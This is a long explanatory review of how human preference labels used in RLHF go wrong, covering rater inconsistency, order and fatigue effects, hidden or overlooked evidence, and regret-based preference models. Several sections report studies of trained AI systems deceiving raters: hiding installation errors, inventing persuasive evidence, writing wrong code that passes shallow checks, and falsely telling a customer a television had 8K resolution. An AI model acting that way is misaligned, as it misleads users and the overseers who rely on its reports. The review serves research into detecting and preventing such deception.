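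The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state only a choice, four of the 15 accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the paper's summary claim that blindness surges to over 50% comes from this result. Six models almost always caught the error, with or without earlier reasons.

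Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly told the model which response it had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this message as intended, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Ordinary labelling runs don't include such messages, but the result matters if the conversation being judged contains someone's opinion of the answer. The 15 models in the study were mostly small or from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may be harder to sway.

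### Asking again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information, includes the repeat test that Wu left out. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance.

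If we assume for simplicity that people always pick a side, there are at least two ways they could give the same answer twice 68% of the time. They may have a moderate preference on every pair and choose their favourite 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is ordinary behaviour under the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of about 1.39 at β = 1. Or they may have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

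A third session would not distinguish the two explanations, since all three answers would agree 52% of the time under either. A fourth would separate them only slightly, with all four answers agreeing 41% of the time under one explanation and 44% under the other. Repeating questions shows how noisy the answers are, but it takes a great many repeats to show whether some answers reflected no preference.

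Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people would answer many comparisons the same way on any day, such as those where one response is correct and the other is wrong, or where only one follows the instructions. Defenders of current practice can reply that most comparisons are this easy. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about political neutrality, emotional support and borderline harm, where developers increasingly ask for judgements and fewer people have settled views.

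Pooling many people's answers also removes much of the noise in any one person's. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

However, comparing two halves of the data reveals only errors that differ between them. If everyone saw the same wording and it pushed them all the same way, both halves would contain the same mistake.

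Ghafouri and colleagues found a possible case of this in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Two differently phrased requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7 out of 100, and one person scored them 100 and 0. Two versions of a harmless question about executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6.2. Across the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find one reactor request more alarming than the other. But if the two requests do mean the same thing, collecting more ratings would not close the 15-point gap between their averages.

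### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. Their data again come from PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

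inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random)

A ratio far below 1 means that the person gave similar scores to prompts within a theme, while one near 1 means that the theme made no difference to the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. They then simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five raters, counting each score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and taking the majority verdict.

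Drawing raters only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everybody, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures, so 11.3% is a better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves. Since everybody rated every prompt, removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

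A more basic problem is that the measure can count raters as inconsistent for telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from innocent to clearly harmful, so a rater who gives a general question about privacy law 10 and a request for help with stalking 95 has a high variance within the privacy theme. The "inconsistent" raters may therefore include some of the most discerning ones, which could also help explain why they gave lower scores to borderline prompts. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a fair number of safety labels, but not that the removed raters had weaker preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

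### Order and forced choice

Position can influence people's choices without their knowing it. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

For AI judges, order effects are easy to measure and often large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

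The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. The summaries were all similar in length and content, and Zarei and colleagues suspect that the judges relied on position because they saw few other differences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, judges picked the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 4.2%.

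The human evidence is less direct, because none of the studies below showed people the same two responses in both orders and recorded which they preferred. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second of two responses by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Order clearly matters in longer lists. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random (*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, 2019). On a rating form with six options in random order, people picked the first 25.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance (*Designing Informative Rating Systems*, 2018). Some of them probably stopped reading at the first option that seemed good enough, which should be less tempting with only two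 responses.

The layout of the form also affects the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 human raters to five versions of a form for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Raters who saw the labels for hate speech and offensive language on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Raters who first went through all their tweets for hate speech, and then again for offensive language, marked 33.5% as hate speech.

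Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave these tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs. The share of tweets with each label varied about twice as much between designs as it had with people, with a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points compared with 2.7 to 3.3. This comparison is rough because the designs differed from the human ones. When the design stayed fixed, the models mostly repeated their own labels, so a developer who only ran such a judge twice on the same design would find it reliable and miss the effect of the design.

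### Fatigue and mood

Raters work for hours, and their judgement may change as they tire. Kern and colleagues found that raters who labelled offensive language first marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive, while those who first labelled all their tweets for hate speech marked 54.4%. Fatigue could explain the difference, but having just looked for hate speech may also have changed what seemed offensive.

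*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Both changes could be signs of fatigue, but the later batches also fell in a busy part of the university term, when the students often labelled the same tweet days or weeks apart, and agreement was lowest for those tweets. The study cannot separate the effects of fatigue and scheduling, and it concerned sentiment labels, not comparisons.

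There is even less evidence on mood. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers raters' mood and fatigue when assigning work, but it simulated both.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain of seeing distressing material for long periods may lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This could bias preference labels in one direction. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it would rise from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap would grow from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

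These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured f or δ, and the evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether preferences drift during a session, whether the drift follows recent exposure to distressing prompts, and whether it persists after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. The most direct test needs records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies and their contractors hold.

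### What the remedies can do

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 extra labels add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot a rater answering at random but too few for finer distinctions. With 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

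Using the repeats to filter the answers is riskier. If the rater who prefers A 80% of the time answers every question twice and the developers keep only the answers that match, 94% of the remaining pairs will favour A (0.64 out of 0.68). The fitted reward gap then doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, and the algorithm treats a moderate preference as a strong one.

Randomising the order is easy and stops position from favouring one model's responses over another's, but position still affects each individual answer. Suppose response A's reward is 2.2 higher than response B's, and coming first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. People then choose A 96% of the time when it comes first and 77% when it comes second. The average is 86%, which implies a reward gap of about 1.9, so the ranking is right but the preference looks weaker than it is.

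A "no preference" option lets people without a view say so. In robot simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, allowing an "about equal" answer reduced errors and sped up learning. Zarei and colleagues gave AI judges an "equal" option and told them to assess each criterion before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the two orders of presentation by 44% to 65%. Answering "equal" in both orders counts as agreement on this measure, so a judge that always answered "equal" would get a perfect score. The option also groups together people who find two responses equally good, people who cannot decide between different strengths, and people who want to finish quickly.

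For human raters, deliberation before answering has the least evidence behind it. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, but has not tested this. Doing so would probably make answers more consistent, though the criteria may depend on how the form introduces them. The person who gave the reply about Kanye West scores of 87 and 54 might have settled on a high score if prompted to consider balance, and on a low one if prompted to consider evasiveness.

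## What raters cannot see or do not notice

A rater can answer carefully and sincerely and still prefer the worse option, because thinking harder helps only if the rater has the relevant facts. Some facts never appear on the rater's screen, and others are there but would take more time or attention to find than the rater can spare.

### Evidence that never reaches the rater

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. They approved, so the system learned the wrong behaviour. Something similar can happen when people rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read or the commands it ran.

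Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. In their set-up, the policy sees everything that happens, a sequence of states s with true total reward G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequences could have produced it. The rater then judges the sequence by the total reward they expect under that belief:

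G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. The rater answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, but with G_obs in place of G. An algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will therefore learn G_obs, however many answers it collects, and the policy will learn to do what looks best to the rater.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The assistant can install CUDA normally, which logs any error, or add a command that suppresses error messages. It can also stop after the driver. The driver is worth 1 and a working CUDA installation 10. A failed installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs 1 more. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these equally likely:

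| What happened | What the log contains | True total reward | Total reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

At β = 1, a rater who knew everything would prefer the hidden failure to the open one 27% of the time, while a rater who sees only the logs would prefer it 88% of the time. The second rater isn't being careless, since their estimate of −2 is the correct average of −5 and 1.

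If CUDA installs successfully half the time, a policy that logs its errors earns 3.5 on average and appears to earn the same. A policy that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so training selects it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong. J is a policy's average true reward, and J_obs is its average reward as the rater sees it. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overrates what the policy did, counting underrating as zero. The underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underrates it, counting overrating as zero.

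A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, meaning that it makes the rater overrate it more and looks better as a result. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. The assistant that hides its errors shows deceptive inflation relative to the one that logs them, with an E⁺ of 1.5 compared with 0.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻, meaning the rater underrates it less, and a lower J, meaning its true return is worse. Lang and colleagues compare such a policy to a doctoral student who spends the entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

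If a given sequence of states always produces the same observation, then a policy that is optimal for the observed reward but not for the true one will provably show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is relative to a policy that is optimal for the true reward but not for the observed one.

The proof is short. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the difference between its two errors:

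J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly optimal policy (higher J_obs) but is worse (lower J), so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification. The same result applies to direct preference optimization, which learns from the same answers.

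Making raters more suspicious can discourage an agent from hiding errors, but it can also lead the agent to take worse actions. In the installer example, hiding errors stops benefiting the agent once the rater thinks a log that mentions only the driver is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. Suppose the rater puts that likelihood at 90%, and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a true reward of 1, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly earns −2.5 on average, and the rater values it accurately. RLHF therefore selects an installation attempt that will probably fail, because the rater would suspect a hidden failure if the agent stopped. This is called overjustification, and simulated training produced the same behaviour.

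How suspicious a rater should be depends on what the policy does. A perfectly rational rater who knew the policy and its environment exactly would be right on average, so J_obs would equal J. But real raters don't know the policy, and it changes during training.

### Evidence the rater overlooks

Showing the rater the full log would remove the ambiguity, but a real log can contain thousands of lines. Xing (July 2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models what happens when the evidence is available but costly to notice:

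log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true reward difference between the two options, and β is the attention this pair receives. The default term η represents anything that biases the rater's answer regardless of merit, such as position or format. The standard Bradley-Terry model sets η to zero and uses the same β for every pair.

The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In this theory, β is the inverse of the cost of information. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula for pooled answers, though the theory does not strictly imply that formula.

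In this formula, a comparison can be hard because the answers are almost equally good or because the rater is unlikely to notice the difference. Suppose two pieces of travel advice have a true gap of 0.2, and the rater gives them full attention (β = 1). Two pieces of medical advice differ by 2 because one contains a dangerous dose, but the rater would have to look up the dose to notice (β = 0.1). With no default, the log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, and raters pick the better answer 55% of the time. The standard algorithm therefore infers a gap of 0.2 for both, which is correct for the travel advice but ten times too small for the medical advice.

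More labels help little when β is low. Xing derives a minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better. For a true gap of 2 and at most a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 2 labels at β = 1 and 82 at β = 0.1, and no number is enough at β = 0. Even these results assume that the learner knows β and that there is no default.

The problem is worse when the learner does not know the raters' attention and defaults. For any rewards, some set of default terms reproduces all the answers exactly, so the answers alone cannot identify the correct rewards. Active query selection cannot compensate for raters' inattention.

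### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also make the answers inconsistent with any single reward function. Xing gives an exact test for this, the cycle condition. A single reward function fits all the answers only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of compared options, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. This is because such a function would make each log-odds a difference between two rewards, and the differences cancel around a loop.

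In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Attention varies between the pairs, and there are no defaults:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds for the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Every majority is right. But the loop adds up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no reward function fits. The algorithm still returns its best compromise. For small ε and equally frequent pairs, this is the least-squares fit. With C's reward fixed at 0, it satisfies

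2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε

which gives r(A) = 8/3 ε and r(B) = 10/3 ε. The algorithm ranks B first, although A is the best option and raters preferred it to B. B's superiority over C is so easy to notice that the fit gives B a high reward, while raters mostly miss how much better A is than C.

The effect also occurs when ε is not tiny. At ε = 0.4, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, but the fitted model predicts that they will prefer A to B only 47% of the time.

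The learned reward also depends on which pairs the learner asks about. If it asks about A and B three times as often as about each of the other pairs, the rewards become 22/7 ε for A and 20/7 ε for B, and the ranking is right again. If it never asks about A and C, there is no loop, and A comes out well ahead. Because the human model is wrong, the choice of queries changes the reward that the learner reaches even with unlimited answers. With a correct model, it would affect only how fast the learner reaches the right reward.

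Comparisons can pass the test even when the learned reward is wrong. If raters favour concise answers by a consistent amount, the log-odds can still sum to zero around every loop, and the algorithm will treat conciseness as part of the reward.

### Looking for cycles in real votes

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The original data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

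Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore fits these votes closely but not exactly, losing about 0.0013 bits per comparison after accounting for sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

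The votes do not show that limited attention is the cause, because they combine many people and many prompts, which can create loops even if everyone pays full attention. For example, one model may be better at poetry and another at code, and different pairs may have received different prompts. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the attention explanation, but it was not significant there (p = 0.088). It was absent for mathematics, where errors should also be hard to spot.

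Xing suggests recording how long raters take, to distinguish close pairs from pairs whose difference the raters overlooked. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore contained some information about the size of the difference (0.035 bits per trial), whereas the choices contained almost none (0.0001 bits). The same difference also affected some participants' choices up to six times as strongly as others'.

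However, the difference between two bars is visible. A rater who overlooks a dangerous dose may take just as long as one who faces a real tie, or may answer quickly and confidently. The experiment does not show that response times would reveal overlooked differences, which matter most for safety.

### Training models to convince hurried evaluators

If people overlook certain errors, training might produce models that make more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to judge answers from language models before and after RLHF, in two tasks where the correct answer was known.

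In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Most people would need several times that long to read the whole passage. One version of the model was trained on a reward fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

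In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly tried a few simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

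| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models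 improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less.

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was true. This is a separate problem from a rater lacking evidence. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which in about 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to persuade.

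Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, this time using the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the learned reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but not the whole original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, nor did they retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task.

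The original team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real raters often have no time to check long sources, and that shortening inputs is common in practice. This is true of some labelling work, but the paper did not describe these choices, and the effect in the reading task is probably much larger than an ordinary RLHF procedure would produce.

The programming result is more reliable. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the reward matched human judgements almost as well as one person's judgements matched another's (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a model rewarded for passing the checks people usually make can get better at passing them without writing more correct programs.

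### Giving raters assistance

Having another AI model check the facts is one way to help raters see more, but it can mislead them when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of assistance for people judging whether statements were accurate. When the assistant showed its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, people relied on it too much, and on items where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help (p < 0.001). A debate and a plain list of search results made no difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong. People may have ignored them.

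In Xing's formula, good assistance would raise β, the weight of the true difference. Showing raters the assistant's verdict also changes η, pushing their answers towards that verdict. This is useful when the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict pushes every rater who uses the assistant towards the same mistake.

Another way to help raters is to show them what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping chatbot that can see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation before finding out whether the product is suitable. A chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the available models had 8K resolution, although neither did. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' actual benefit fell.

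The alternative method simulates the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes, because its words do not change how the simulated television turns out. Liang and colleagues generated the training labels with a language model that acted as the customer, then tested the two resulting chatbots with 200 people:

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Rating after simulated outcome |
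|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which was better. The improvement is large, but the setting was favourable because the benefit score depended largely on whether a product met a stated requirement, which is easy to simulate. Advice whose effects take years or depend on many later decisions would be much harder to simulate, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

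### Modelling the rater's beliefs

Another approach leaves the rater uninformed but corrects for the rater's ignorance in the algorithm. If the algorithm takes into account that the rater believes the robot hand is holding the ball, it can treat the rater's approval as approval of holding the ball.

Lang and colleagues tested a corrected version of RLHF on four variants of their software-installation examples, giving the algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

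Even the corrected version learned to suppress error messages in the CUDA example described earlier, where the installation succeeds half the time and the rater thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's answers therefore determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is, and not the reward for each one. A reward function that gives much more reward to success with suppressed errors fits the answers as well as the true one, and training on it would still encourage the assistant to suppress errors.

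Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the program works". The rater's judgement of an observation is then

judgement = Σ (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present) × (reward of that feature)

If the rater's beliefs are known, each judgement gives the learner one linear equation for the unknown rewards. These equations determine the value of every possible outcome if the rater's beliefs, across all observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur. If the rater always believes that two features are present to the same degree, the learner can infer only the sum of their rewards and cannot determine the value of an outcome that has one without the other.

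The learner would still need to know the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the rater's own if some linear translation between the two sets agrees with those beliefs. They suggest looking for such features in the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested this suggestion.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (November 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues object that belief models are impractical for open-ended tasks because somebody must specify the possible beliefs by hand. They add a second AI model, a monitor, that reads the full record of what the agent did and describes any deception it finds. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation against the record. The agent loses reward for each confirmed deception, while the monitor gains reward for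 correct accusations and loses it for false ones. The monitor and the agent train together, so the monitor can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

In the installer example, hiding errors raises the apparent reward from 3.5 to 4.5 and leads to a hidden failure half the time. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, any penalty above 2 makes hiding errors score worse on average than leaving them visible. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even if the verifier makes mistakes, provided they are too small to make a false report score better than a true one.

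In tests on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also beat them at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a simulated shopping task. It worked even when the monitor was noticeably weaker than the agent. The method uses records that a person would have no time to read, but it can only penalise what those records contain. For example, neither the monitor nor the rater would see an error message that was suppressed and never saved to a file.

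## What people compare and what the algorithm assumes they compare

A careful rater who sees everything can still mislead the algorithm if it relies on a wrong assumption about what the rater is comparing. For short clips, most methods apply the Bradley-Terry model to the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside each clip. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a training method for such clips, still describes this as the usual assumption.

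The partial return leaves out where a clip starts and what happens after it ends. In chess, where the only reward comes from winning, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero, but a good player would usually have a clear preference between two such clips.

### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a clip departs from the best available decisions. They call this departure regret. Its definition uses the state value V*(s), the total reward an agent would collect from state s onwards if it made the best possible decisions:

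partial return = sum of the rewards in the clip

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Regret is thus the difference between what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip and what it can still achieve by the end, counting what it has already collected. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

where σ is the logistic function, as before.

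Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but has not yet crashed when the clip ends. In the other, the car is already in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 5, the first car can no longer avoid crashing, and the second could not have avoided the scrape:

| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
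|---|---|---|
| State value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| State value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

People would choose the car heading for the wall 99% of the time if they judged by partial return, but practically never if they judged by regret.

The formula for regret above applies when every action has a fixed outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps of the clip, where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under this formula, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the question is asked.

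### What unlimited answers would reveal

A learner can also infer more from regret-based answers. Knox and colleagues proved that if people compared every possible pair of clips infinitely often and answered according to regret, any reward function that best fitted the answers would have the same optimal policies as the true one. In this sense, the reward is identifiable. The result holds because clips containing only optimal decisions have zero regret, and all others have more. People would therefore rank the optimal clips highest, and together those clips show the best actions in every state.

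Partial return lacks this guarantee in three contexts, one of which is when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability, so gambling is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10. An error-free rater who judges by partial return will rank the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These rankings are therefore not enough to determine whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize were 11, and the safe one to both if it were 9.

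The guarantee also fails when a task's length can vary, because comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point. A robot that loses 1 point per step will hurry to its goal, while one that gains 1 point per step will avoid reaching it, and the same comparisons fit both reward functions equally well.

In the remaining context, people compare clips of a single step. Their choices give no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one and can change which policy is best.

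### An experiment with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues used a game to test which model describes people better. In the game, a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move costs $1 or $2, adjusted for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules, drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or were not paying attention, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

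Regret predicted the answers slightly better than partial return. The average loss was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with partial return and 0.69 with random guessing, so the recorded answer typically received a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. State values still mattered. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (p < 0.0001).

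The researchers then fitted rewards to parts of the data and computed the best policy for each. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had added a second batch of pairs to compensate for partial return's missing zero point, and without those pairs partial return did worse than driving at random.

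The game was a favourable test for regret because the learner had to estimate only six weights and could work out the best route for any candidate reward. Repeatedly working out the best behaviour is much harder in a complex task, which helps explain why partial return remains popular. Contrastive preference learning, a later method, avoids this step by learning a policy directly from regret-based answers.

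### When the algorithm mistakes regret for reward

Suppose people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm will fit a score to each step so that the sums explain people's answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that it will learn the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treat it as a reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other.

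This mistake is harmless if the algorithm learns the advantages exactly, since a policy that maximises their sum will always take the best action. The policy will also learn faster, because each score already reflects the action's long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the partial-return assumption has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

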